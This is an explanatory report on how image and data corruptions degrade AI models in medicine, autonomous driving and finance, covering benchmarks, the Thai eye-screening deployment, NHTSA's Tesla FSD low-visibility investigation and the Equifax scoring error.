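ViT-B/16, a transformer, lost 6.9 points and ResNet-50 lost 19.2, although they started only 3.5 points apart. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 made about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, but here it made about a third more. Di Salvo and colleagues suspect the cause is the small size of some training sets. The training settings may also have put ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, since all the networks used the same learning rate and ResNet-50 trailed AlexNet even on clean images. A team can't assume that models will rank the same on scans as on ImageNet-C.

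Di Salvo and colleagues also trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on their corruptions and compared this with training with RandAugment, which applies random general-purpose alterations. All scores are areas under the curve (AUC) on corrupted images. With two classes, AUC is the percentage chance that the model ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50.

| Training | Pneumonia X-rays | Chest X-rays, 14 findings | Pathology slides | All 12 datasets |
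|---|---|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 84.7 | 66.2 | 92.5 | 84.1 |
| RandAugment | +8.7 | +3.2 | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| Medical corruptions, tested category left out | +7.9 | +4.7 | +3.2 | +4.0 |
| Medical corruptions, all included | +12.6 | +10.1 | +7.2 | +9.2 |

In the third row, the network is trained on some categories of corruption and tested on another. The advantage over RandAugment then almost vanishes, so most of the benefit of medical knowledge comes from training on the corruptions in the test. This benefit is weak evidence of general robustness, but it is useful to a hospital that knows its scanner's faults.

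### From image scores to diagnoses

In pathology, colour is the obvious thing to test because staining and lighting affect it. *MedMamba* (2024) altered the colour temperature of blood-cell images, which makes them look warmer or cooler, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.1%, tripling its error rate from 1.6% to 4.9%. On ultrasound images of fetuses, shifting the picture sideways or up and down had a more obvious effect than other changes and lowered accuracy by 3.4%.

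*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models outline brain tumours on MRI scans. It scored the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines, where 1 is a perfect match. MedSAM, a network for outlining structures in medical images, scored 0.878 on clean scans after full retraining on this task. General corruptions lowered the score by 0.022 on average, and MRI-specific ones such as ghosting lowered it by 0.011.

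Neither experiment measured whether diagnoses changed. A slightly different outline may not affect treatment, but an average loss of 0.011 could include a few small tumours that the model missed completely. To find out, researchers would have to give doctors the model's output for clean and degraded versions of the same scans and count how often their decisions changed.

Cui and colleagues conclude that medical corruptions damage outlining disproportionately, because nine of the 15 worst were specific to medicine. But 28 of the 40 corruptions in their full benchmark are specific to medicine, so a majority among the worst would be expected. The average losses also differ little. For the fully retrained MedSAM, the average loss over five datasets was 0.026 for medical corruptions and 0.021 for general ones. For a second network, SAM-Med2D, the two figures are almost equal.

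Like Kar and colleagues, they used structural similarity (SSIM) to set the strength of each corruption, from 0.90–0.98 at the mildest level to 0.50–0.59 at the strongest. Corruptions at the same level can still affect a diagnosis more or less severely, because SSIM averages over the whole image and a thin streak across a tumour barely lowers the score.

### Vision-language models on medical images

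Cui and colleagues also asked five vision-language models 500 questions about medical images. Gemini-2.5-flash, a general-purpose model, was the most accurate on clean images, at 67.0%, but its accuracy fell by 36.1 points when the images were corrupted. GPT-4o-mini, also general-purpose, fell by about 6 points from 50.0%. The three models trained for medicine each fell by less than 8 points, and MedGemma fell the least, by 3.1.

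Gemini's loss is far too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. The worst corruptions, motion blur and Gaussian blur, reportedly cause losses of only about 8 points. Given the five models' individual losses, an average over all of them would have to be above 10, so the breakdown by corruption probably leaves Gemini out, and we can't tell from it which corruptions hurt Gemini. Gemini may also have declined to answer questions about images it couldn't read, but someone would have to read its replies to find out.

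MedGemma's small loss is also hard to interpret, because Cui and colleagues didn't repeat the questions without images to measure how much the images helped it. On a task that does need the image, drawing a box around a structure, its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 22.3%.

For the box-drawing task, the researchers adapted the medical models with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They blame such fine-tuning for the loss of robustness. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because it set box drawing with fine-tuning against question answering without it, and the difference could come from the task. The outlining experiments are better evidence, since they compared training methods on the same task. Overlap fell by 0.048 with LoRA and by 0.025 with retraining of all the weights.

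In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2025) found that corruption severely reduced the performance of existing medical models. They then used LoRA to adapt one of the models with up to 10% of the clean training images, and report that this made it more robust. This is compatible with the previous finding, because LoRA can improve on a model with no training for the task and still be less robust than full retraining. They also disagree with the design of MedMNIST-C, and instead apply the same general corruptions to every kind of image, at higher resolution. Using the same corruptions makes scores easier to compare, but it means testing chest X-rays with zoom blur, which an X-ray machine is unlikely to produce.

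### The eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels of the retina, can cause blindness if doctors find it too late. Thailand wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes for it every year but had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and a result could take up to ten weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had developed a model that identified the disease with over 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result within ten minutes.

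Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied what happened when nurses in 11 Thai clinics used a deep learning system in screenings. The researchers visited regularly for eight months, watched the screenings and interviewed the nurses.

The system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and set it to reject any below a quality threshold, to avoid unreliable results. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and many pictures had blurred or dark areas. The share of patients affected could be higher than a fifth. If 20% of photographs fail and each patient needs one photograph per eye, 36% of patients have at least one failure when the failures are independent ($1-0.8^2$), and 20% when both photographs always fail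 together. A dark room affects both photographs, so the true figure is probably in between.

At first, patients whose photographs the system rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people without a car or who couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses lost time retaking or editing pictures, and were frustrated when the system rejected an image in which they could see no sign of disease. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they feared a referral would cause the patients hardship.

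The internet connection caused further delays. Each photograph took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With two photographs per patient, sent one after the other, a clinic could screen at most 20 to 30 patients an hour. One nurse said her patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and she could screen only ten in the first two hours.

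The system also helped nurses identify positive cases at once and refer those patients sooner, and one nurse screened 1,000 patients on her own. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), Beede explains that the researchers changed the rule for rejected photographs during the study. Instead of automatically referring every patient whose photograph was rejected, they had eye specialists review the photograph alongside the patient's medical records. This spared some patients an unnecessary journey, missed work and worry.

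These burdens are documented, but none of the accounts describes a patient who lost sight because the system rejected or misread a photograph. The patients were under medical supervision, which is meant to prevent such harm, so we can't tell from the study how safe the system would be without supervision.

A larger trial in Thailand's national screening programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, had specialists check every image as a precaution. It included 7,651 patients and reported 94.7% accuracy in detecting sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), but this figure combines people with signs of disease, people with poor eyesight and people whose photographs were ungradable. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Google Thailand, 2025) announced a plan for about a million AI-assisted screenings over ten years,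 free for patients.

### A wrong answer or none

Google chose to have the system refuse doubtful pictures, but a refusal can lead to a missed disease if the patient never makes the second trip. In an invented example of the trade-off, 200 of 1,000 patients have their photographs rejected, and ten of those 200 need treatment. Three in ten patients who are told only that their picture was unusable don't make the trip, while everyone told of a suspected disease does. If forced to answer, the model would find eight of the ten cases and wrongly flag 38 of the 190 healthy patients. A specialist could read 160 of the same photographs without error, including eight of the ten cases.

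| What happens to the 200 patients | Told to travel | Cases missed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Refer all of them | 200 | 3 |
| Use the model's answer anyway | 46 | 2 |
| A specialist reads the photographs, then refers | 48 | 0.6 |

With these numbers, referring everyone misses more cases than using a model that is often wrong. If only one referred patient in ten failed to attend, referring everyone would miss one case and the model would miss two. A false "all clear" may also do more harm than a missed appointment, because the patient has no reason to come back before the next screening, whereas a patient whose photograph was rejected knows that nobody has checked the eye. Specialist review is the best option in either case, which supports the change that Beede and colleagues made, but it takes up the time of specialists, who are scarce in Thailand.

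In a real clinic, disease may be more common among patients whose photographs are rejected than among those whose photographs are accepted, because advanced retinopathy can cause bleeding inside the eye that clouds the image. In that case, a rejected photograph is a warning sign, and treating it as only a technical fault would delay care for some of the sickest patients.

### Who gets the bad photographs

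An overall rejection rate can hide large differences between clinics. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* puts the share of images rejected in Thailand at 8% to 39%. If two clinics at the ends of this range took the same number of photographs, their combined rejection rate would be 23.5%, which is far from the rate at either clinic. Equipment is one likely cause of the differences. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists cameras in the Thai programme with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. Clinics also differ in lighting and internet speed.

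Older people are more likely to have a blurred photograph, because cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, are much more common in old age. If a system rejects most of these pictures, its accuracy on the rest can look excellent while older patients make most of the extra trips. If it accepts them, older patients may get most of the wrong answers. A trial should therefore report, for each clinic, camera and age group, the share of patients rejected, the errors among those accepted, and the share of rejected patients who eventually had an examination. Each group needs enough patients to make these figures reasonably precise. With 50 patients and a true rejection rate of 20%, the standard error of the measured rate is 5.7 percentage points.

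### What the FDA asks of makers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally regulates software that diagnoses disease from images as a medical device. Congress exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, but Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) notes that the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

The FDA's main document on such systems, published in January 2025, is still a draft. It covers AI devices from design to monitoring after sale. MedTech Dive (2026) reports that Michelle Tarver, head of the FDA's device centre, plans to issue the final version, and that makers must train on data that reflect the device's intended patients. The final version is on the "B-list", the second group in the FDA's list of planned guidance. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA increasingly expects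 makers to test performance across representative populations and to watch for drift, a gradual change in performance after sale.

If the maker of an eye-screening system intends to sell it to clinics with cheap cameras or dim rooms, representative data should include photographs taken in those conditions. Monitoring should cover rejected photographs as well as errors, because the first sign of a worn camera may be a rise in rejections.

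In August 2025, the FDA finished guidance on planned changes to AI devices. A manufacturer can describe in advance which changes it will make and how it will assess them. This suits a company that expects to retrain its model for new cameras, but it fits less well with test-time adaptation, because nobody can check each new version of the model before use.

Knobbe Martens, quoting the FDA, points out that guidance of this kind doesn't create legally enforceable duties. When the Thai study appeared in 2020, the American and European approval rules focused mainly on accuracy and didn't explicitly require proof that a system improved patients' health. A maker can raise a system's accuracy by having it reject more photographs, so a clinic choosing a system should ask for both the accuracy and the rejection rate, measured with cameras and lighting like the clinic's own.

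## Autonomous driving: judging perception in fog, snow, rain and glare

A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres a second, so it has to detect objects ahead even when its sensor data is poor, or recognise early that it can't and respond safely.

### Cameras, lidar and radar in bad weather

A camera records light from the scene. Lidar sends out pulses of near-infrared laser light and measures an object's distance from the time the reflected light takes to return. Radar does this with radio waves, and it also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding.

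| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Contrast falls with distance | Weaker echoes, plus false ones from droplets | Little effect |
| Rain | Drops on the lens, spray, reflections on the road | Echoes from spray; a wet road deflects the pulse | Shorter range in heavy rain |
| Snow | Flakes hide objects, and lying snow hides lane markings | False echoes from flakes | Little effect, unless slush covers the sensor |
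| Low sun | Pure white areas with no detail | Some extra noise | None |

Fog weakens a lidar signal twice, because the pulse crosses it in both directions. By the fog formula used earlier for synthetic images, a car 100 metres away in fog with 200 metres of visibility keeps 22% of its contrast in a camera image, while its lidar echo keeps 5% of its clear-air strength, if fog scatters laser light about as much as visible light. Echoes also weaken with the square of the distance, so a lidar that can just detect a car at 250 metres in clear air would detect it at about 78 metres in this fog.

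Car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the width of a typical fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unchanged. But radar captures little detail in any weather. If it can only separate directions 2 degrees apart, two objects 100 metres away merge when they are less than 3.5 metres apart, and a parked van's echo can hide that of a pedestrian beside it.

### Why one missed object matters more than the average

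Suppose two detectors each find pedestrians, on average, in 90% of the frames in which they appear. The first misses everyone in every tenth frame, but software that tracks objects over time can bridge those gaps. The second finds the same nine pedestrians out of ten in every frame and never finds the tenth, so a car that relies on it is more likely to hit someone.

Summary scores for 3D detection can hide such failures too. A common one, from the nuScenes collection of driving recordings, is

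$$\text{NDS}=\frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\text{mAP}+\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(1-\min(1,e_k)\big)\right]$$

The nuScenes detection score (NDS), usually multiplied by 100, combines mAP, the mean average precision over ten object classes, with five errors $e_k$ that measure mistakes in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. If a detector with an average precision of 50% for pedestrians and errors of about 0.3 stopped detecting pedestrians altogether, it would lose about 2.5 points through mAP and 3.5 through the errors. A drop of 6 points could therefore come from slightly worse results across all classes or from a complete failure to detect pedestrians.

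### Camera-only and fused detection under corruption

*RESBev* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on nuScenes with a protocol adapted from RoboBEV, a corruption benchmark for networks that merge several camera views into one overhead map of the surroundings. BEVFormer uses six cameras, and BEVFusion combines the cameras with lidar. The table gives the average NDS over three strengths of corruption, with and without the paper's repair method, also called RESBev.

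| Condition | BEVFormer | With RESBev | BEVFusion | With RESBev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51.8 | 53.3 | 70.9 | 71.7 |
| Fog | 34.8 | 51.4 | 52.8 | 72.0 |
| Snow | 30.2 | 50.9 | 51.9 | 71.9 |
| Too bright | 40.3 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 70.2 |
| Dark | 26.7 | 51.3 | 52.8 | 70.3 |
| Some cameras black | 29.8 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 70.6 |

With damaged camera images, the fused network still scored about as well as the camera-only network did in clear conditions. But it lost 18 points in fog, slightly more than BEVFormer's 17. Adding lidar raised the score in clear conditions more than it reduced the losses from damaged images.

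The test also favours fusion, because Zhuo and colleagues describe corrupting only the camera images, whereas real fog would weaken the lidar as well. BEVFusion's scores are strangely uniform, between 51.9 and 53.1 for all seven natural corruptions. A network that had learned to ignore useless camera images would get the same score each time, equal to its score with lidar alone. Running BEVFusion with the cameras switched off would show whether that score is about 52, or higher, which would mean the corrupted images are lowering the score.

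RESBev relies on the fact that most of a street scene was already there a moment ago:

1. Take the network's internal top-down map from the previous moment and the car's own movement since then.
2. Predict what the map should look like now.
3. Search the map made from the current, damaged images for details that fit the prediction.
4. Add those details to the prediction, with a learned factor between 0 and 1 that controls how much to add.

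Experiments support two of the design choices. On LSS, an older network, repairing the top-down map gave a score of 31.6 for marking the area that vehicles occupy, compared with 16.4 for repairing the features of each camera image and 18.7 for repairing the final output. Predicting the map from past data gave 30.1, while blending old and new maps directly gave 20 to 22 because blending carries the damage into the result.

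The main results are harder to believe. With RESBev, BEVFusion scored higher in fog (72.0) than on clean images (71.7). SimpleBEV, another camera network, scored between 33.71 and 33.79 on all seven natural corruptions, whether the images were foggy, too bright or partly missing. Such similar scores would make sense if RESBev took almost nothing from the current images. Its score should then decline as errors build up, but LSS lost less than 2% in fog in a test with 50 damaged frames in a row.

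Some of the scores without RESBev look too low as well. The "cameras black" test removes one, two or four of the six views, an average of 39%. If LSS had missed only the vehicles in those views, its score would have fallen from 33 to about 20, but it fell to 10. Someone else should repeat these experiments before a team relies on the results.

Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their predictor, which works from past frames, can't anticipate a car that suddenly drives into the scene. Average scores hide this weakness because most vehicles in a frame were also visible in the one before, so a network can score well by carrying them over and still miss the one that emerges from the fog. A safety test should separately score objects that first come into range after the corruption has started. RESBev also slowed BEVFormer from 2.7 to 2.4 frames a second, and at the lower rate a car doing 30 metres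 a second travels 12.5 metres between frames.

### Driving models that answer questions

Developers are also trying vision-language models in cars, to describe a scene or choose an action. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) tested five models with up to 10 billion weights, two of them built for driving. They added glare, fog, motion blur 15 to 34 pixels long, or two to four blurred patches that imitate dirt on the lens to the images. The table gives accuracy on 1,117 questions about nuScenes scenes, such as how many cars are visible. The last column gives the expected calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy.

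| Model | Clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Dirty lens | Calibration error, clean → glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 40.6% | 41.5% | 40.9% | 49.5 → 63.4 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.3% | 54.7 → 63.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 42.3% | 39.8% | 44.7% | 29.5 → 40.4 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B (driving) | 35.3% | 36.4% | 37.7% | 36.3% | 37.2% | 23.8 → 22.0 |
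| Alpamayo-1.5-10B (driving) | 50.0% | 45.1% | 47.4% | 44.2% | 43.6% | 19.1 → 21.9 |

Glare hurt the three general-purpose models more than any other condition did, and their confidence didn't fall with their accuracy. If Qwen was overconfident at every level, which its figures suggest, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its calibration error. That comes to about 92% on clean images and 93% in glare, while its accuracy fell from 42% to 30%. On these estimates, a car designed to request help when Qwen's confidence dropped would not have done so in glare.

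Mammen and colleagues also tried an uncertainty score that takes the image into account. In glare, its AUC for telling LLaVA-OneVision's right answers from wrong ones fell from 65% to 52%, barely better than guessing.

The fog in this test was a flat overlay that ignores distance, so its very small effect in the table may not carry over to real fog. In the driving-scene comparison described earlier, results from this kind of overlay matched those from real fog poorly. DriveFusionQA's small gains under corruption could be due to chance, or could mean that the model makes little use of the images.

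On 1,000 questions from French driving-theory tests, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. Mammen and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that the models still make some use of damaged images, but confirming this would require testing the models without images.

They then applied Visual Evidence Augmentation, which highlights the parts of an image the model attends to. On the nuScenes questions, it recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points Qwen had lost in glare but lowered LLaVA-OneVision's score in every condition. Alpamayo gained 7 to 8 points on the theory questions. Part of that gain may come from longer replies, because the listed settings allow four times as much text per answer in those runs as in the ordinary ones. But Alpamayo gained about as much on clean nuScenes images, where the settings list no such difference. The method usually added less than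 a second, but for one model on one set of questions it added up to 3 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels 90 metres.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

The clearest public case of this problem on real roads is an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system that the driver must constantly supervise. It relies on cameras.

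On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system, covering about 2.4 million vehicles. The opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes that happened in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while FSD was in use. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury.

On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. By then it covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA was examining six more recent incidents that might be related. NHTSA's notice for this stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), focuses on the "degradation detection system", software Tesla introduced when it began phasing out radar in mid-2021. The system is supposed to detect when the camera images are too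 poor and warn the driver in time. It resembles the quality gates described earlier, except that the driver may have only seconds to react.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system detected no problem or warned too late. In each of these, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

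Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla's own analysis was that the update, had it been installed, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, which is a weaker claim than that it would have prevented them. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* drops the "may" and calls the result a failing grade. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

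The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying all such crashes consistently, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. The count also doesn't give a crash rate. Judging whether FSD does worse in fog than an unaided driver would require knowing how far each has driven in fog.

### The July 2026 request and where the case stands

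On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility and then to alert the driver, and how often the system raises false alarms or misses real problems. These are the right measurements, and a maker should have them before selling such a system.

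In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" driver alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has also asked for the reasons and any tests of the effect on safety. A quieter alert would be defensible if the old one went off so often that drivers ignored it, but only data on false alarms and reaction times can show that.

NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In an earlier letter, the agency had objected to messages implying that the system is safe without continuous monitoring. Drivers who believe such messages have less reason to watch the road in fog.

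The request that drew most attention concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras. Its contents aren't public, and Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents then on NHTSA's investigation page were blacked out or were requests to black something out.

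Tesla had to answer by 12 August 2026 or risk fines of up to $27,874 a day per violation. On 6 August NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for one question, about changes meant to reduce false detections and needless braking. By early December 2026, news coverage showed neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. An engineering analysis is more serious than a preliminary evaluation, but it can still end without a recall.

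| Statement | Basis | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Nine crashes occurred in poor visibility with FSD in use | Tesla's reports and other reports that NHTSA reviewed | Documented, possibly incomplete |
| Alerts came too late or not at all | Incident data that NHTSA reviewed | The agency's preliminary finding |
| The update may have affected three of the nine | Tesla's analysis | The company's estimate |
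| FSD has a safety defect | NHTSA's "alleged defect" | Undecided |
| The crashes happened because Tesla gave up radar | Critics' inference | Not established |

### Cameras alone or several sensors

The case for using only cameras starts from the fact that sensors can disagree. Suppose a camera system and a radar each miss 5% of obstacles and each raise one false alarm per 1,000 kilometres, independently. A car that brakes when either reports an obstacle misses only 0.25% of obstacles, but it brakes needlessly twice as often as a car with one sensor. A car that brakes only when both agree has almost no false alarms, but it misses nearly 10% of obstacles. Needless hard braking on a motorway can also cause a crash, so adding a second sensor can make a car less safe if the two are badly combined. Playtech notes that radar also produces stray reflections and mistakes one object for another.

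Extra sensors add to the cost of every car and need calibration, cleaning and repair. Putting cheaper hardware in more cars also brings in more driving data to learn from. In a statement quoted by NHTSA, Tesla claimed that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes (about 200 million miles a day), and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange situation, however rare. That volume helps the system learn unusual scenes, but it doesn't show that FSD can handle all of them safely. Data from rare conditions helps only if someone finds and labels it, and Tesla told NHTSA that it had trouble doing that even for crashes.

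Data also can't restore what a camera didn't record. According to NHTSA, Tesla said in April 2025 that its "direct photon-counting" removes the effect of glare. Presumably the software works from raw sensor readings instead of a processed image. That could preserve detail that processing would turn white, but not detail lost because the sensor had reached its limit. It would do little about fog, because scattered light mixes with light from the scene before reaching the lens.

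Using several sensors helps because they fail in different conditions. The arithmetic above is valid only if the sensors miss objects independently, which is roughly true of a camera and a radar in fog but not of a camera and a lidar, since fog weakens both. Lidar helps more at night, because it emits its own light.

Disagreement between sensors can also be useful. If radar tracks a moving car ahead but the cameras detect nothing there, the cameras have probably failed, and the car can slow down and warn the driver. NHTSA describes FSD losing track of a vehicle in front, and car radar is best at tracking moving vehicles. Radar might therefore have helped in some of these crashes, though nobody has published a test of that.

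Even Musk reportedly accepted part of this argument. According to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which summarises an article by the news site Electrek, he once wrote privately that high-resolution radar with cameras would be better than cameras alone, but that no radar was good enough. If this second-hand account is right, the dispute is partly about the quality of radars, which can change.

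For fog and glare, the evidence favours adding a second sensor that doesn't depend on light, provided the maker shows that it doesn't cause too many false alarms. But a car with radar or lidar isn't necessarily safer than one without. BEVFusion's 18-point losses show that a fused system can perform poorly when one of its inputs goes bad.

### A test plan

The first thing to work out is how far ahead the car must see. A car travelling at speed $v$ that starts braking after a delay $t$ and slows at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

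$$d = vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The table assumes a stationary obstacle and braking at 6 metres per second squared, which is plausible on a wet road. On snow, the car might brake at half that rate or less.

| Speed | Driver takes over after 3 seconds | Car brakes by itself after 0.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 58 m | 23 m |
| 80 km/h | 108 m | 52 m |
| 110 km/h | 169 m | 93 m |

In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a driver travelling at 80 km/h can't stop in time if the car alerts them only when an obstacle appears. The car therefore has to warn the driver when visibility drops, before any obstacle comes into view. A team could test the warning on a closed track.

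1. Choose the conditions and measure them. Use fog with visibilities of 50, 100 and 200 metres, several rates of rain and snowfall, dust, and a low sun close to the camera's line of sight. Include a dirty lens, a clear-weather baseline and sudden changes, such as driving from sunshine into a fog bank. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility leaves out ordinary rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can deal with, but a general test should include both.

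2. Place realistic targets on the road: a stopped car, a slower car ahead, a dummy pedestrian in dark clothes and a fallen load. Record the distance at which the system first detects each one and keeps hold of it. Compare the worst distances, as well as the average, with the table.

3. Count approaches, not frames. Thirty frames of the same missed pedestrian are one failure. If the system detects the target in time on all of 300 independent approaches, the true miss rate is probably below 1% (the 95% limit is about 3 divided by the number of approaches). Twenty successful runs leave room for a miss rate of about 14%.

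4. Time the warning. Start the clock when the distance at which the system can detect a target falls below the distance it needs at its current speed, and stop it when the driver gets an alert. Report the slowest cases and the runs with no alert. On long drives in good weather, count false warnings too, because drivers learn to ignore a system that keeps crying wolf.

5. Test the fallback with drivers who don't know when the fog is coming, and with one who doesn't respond. The car should slow down while it can still see far enough to stop, keep steering during the handover, and look for a safe place to stop if nobody takes over. Switching itself off at the moment of the alert isn't a safe fallback, and neither is stopping in a traffic lane in fog.

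6. Repeat the runs with each sensor blocked or switched off, and again after any software update that affects perception or alerts. Recorded sensor data can cover much of the repeat testing, but not the fallback, because a recording doesn't change when the car brakes.

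## Finance: judging models fed by faulty records and document images

Most models in finance work on records, such as loan applications, account histories and prices. Errors in these records are usually harder to see than blur in a photograph, because a wrong number looks much like a right one.

### Plausible wrong values

| Fault | Example | What the model receives | A check that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
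| Stale price | A data feed repeats yesterday's price | A return of 0% on a day the price fell | Look for repeated closing prices |
| Wrong unit | An applicant enters monthly income as annual income | A twelfth of the true income | Compare income with rent and loan size |
| Duplicate | Two merged systems both list the same debt | Twice the true debt | Match account numbers and amounts |
| Mismatched customer | A program merges two people with the same name | Someone else's missed payments | Match date of birth and address too |
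| Missing field | A self-employed applicant has no payslip | A gap or a placeholder | Count empty cells by type of applicant |
| Software change | New code uses the wrong date | Wrong account ages | Rerun old records after every change |

A single fault can produce several wrong values. Suppose a fund closes at 100, 97 and 98 on three days, but the feed repeats 100 on the second day. The recorded return is then 0% instead of −3% on the second day, and −2% instead of +1% on the third. Unit errors can be larger. *CURED* (2026), a program for demonstrating data errors, can imitate a unit error by multiplying a number by 10.

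Zhong and Wu (2026), in *Reliability-Aware ETF Tail-Risk Monitoring*, tested such faults on a model that estimates value at risk, here the daily loss that a fund should exceed on only 5% of days. They give each day's data a fault score:

$$Q = 0.30\,q_{\text{miss}}+0.35\,q_{\text{ohlc}}+0.15\,q_{\text{jump}}+0.10\,q_{\text{vol}}+0.10\,q_{\text{stale}}$$

Here $q_{\text{miss}}$ is the share of six important fields that are missing, and $q_{\text{ohlc}}$ is 1 if the day's prices are inconsistent, for example if the high is below the low. The next two terms rise towards 1 for unusual returns and trading volumes, and $q_{\text{stale}}$ is 1 if the closing price keeps repeating. The system marks a day yellow if $Q$ is above 0.25 and red if it is above 0.60. On an otherwise ordinary day, a stale price adds only 0.10 and four missing fields add 0.20, so either fault alone leaves the day green. A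 team that copies this score should add a separate alarm for stale prices.

Zhong and Wu then removed fields, flattened prices or made them contradictory in about 15% of the rows that the model received in use. Losses exceeded the model's estimate 5.80% of the time with clean data and 5.78% with faulty data, a difference of about one prediction in some 4,500. The model also uses weeks of earlier prices, which may explain why a bad day did so little harm. But the rate can stay the same even if faulty data makes estimates too high on some days and too low on others.

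### The Equifax coding error of 2022

Equifax is one of the companies that collect Americans' borrowing histories and sell reports and credit scores to lenders. On 17 March 2022, it changed the code on a server that calculates scores. The fullest public account is the *Consent Order* (2025), which contains the findings of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. After the change, some calculations used a fixed date instead of the current one, which produced wrong values for some attributes. Attributes are the facts about a borrower that a scoring formula takes as input, such as whether the person had ever been 60 days late on a credit card.

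The CFPB didn't publish the fixed date, but an invented one shows how the error could work. Suppose the server used 1 March 2021 as the current date throughout March 2022. A card opened in March 2020 would appear to be one year old instead of two, and a payment missed in February 2021 would appear to be one month old instead of 13. Both errors would tend to lower the score. A payment missed in September 2021 would appear to be in the future, so the program might ignore it and the score might rise. All these values would pass a range check.

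The scoring formulas, including FICO's, worked as designed, but their inputs were wrong, and the errors fed into lenders' decisions. Because the fault was in the data and not in a learned model, retraining the formulas or making them more robust would not have fixed the cause. Equifax also sold some of the wrong attributes to customers whose own formulas may then have produced wrong scores.

The accounts of its size differ, partly because they count different things.

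| Question | Equifax's account | CFPB's findings |
|---|---|---|
| When did it end? | 6 April 2022 | 8 April 2022 |
| How many scores moved? | Fewer than 300,000 people had a shift of 25 points or more | Over 600,000 scores were at least 10 points too low, and 139,000 fell by 25 or more |
| What did it change? | A small number of people may have received a different credit decision | Thousands may have been offered worse terms |

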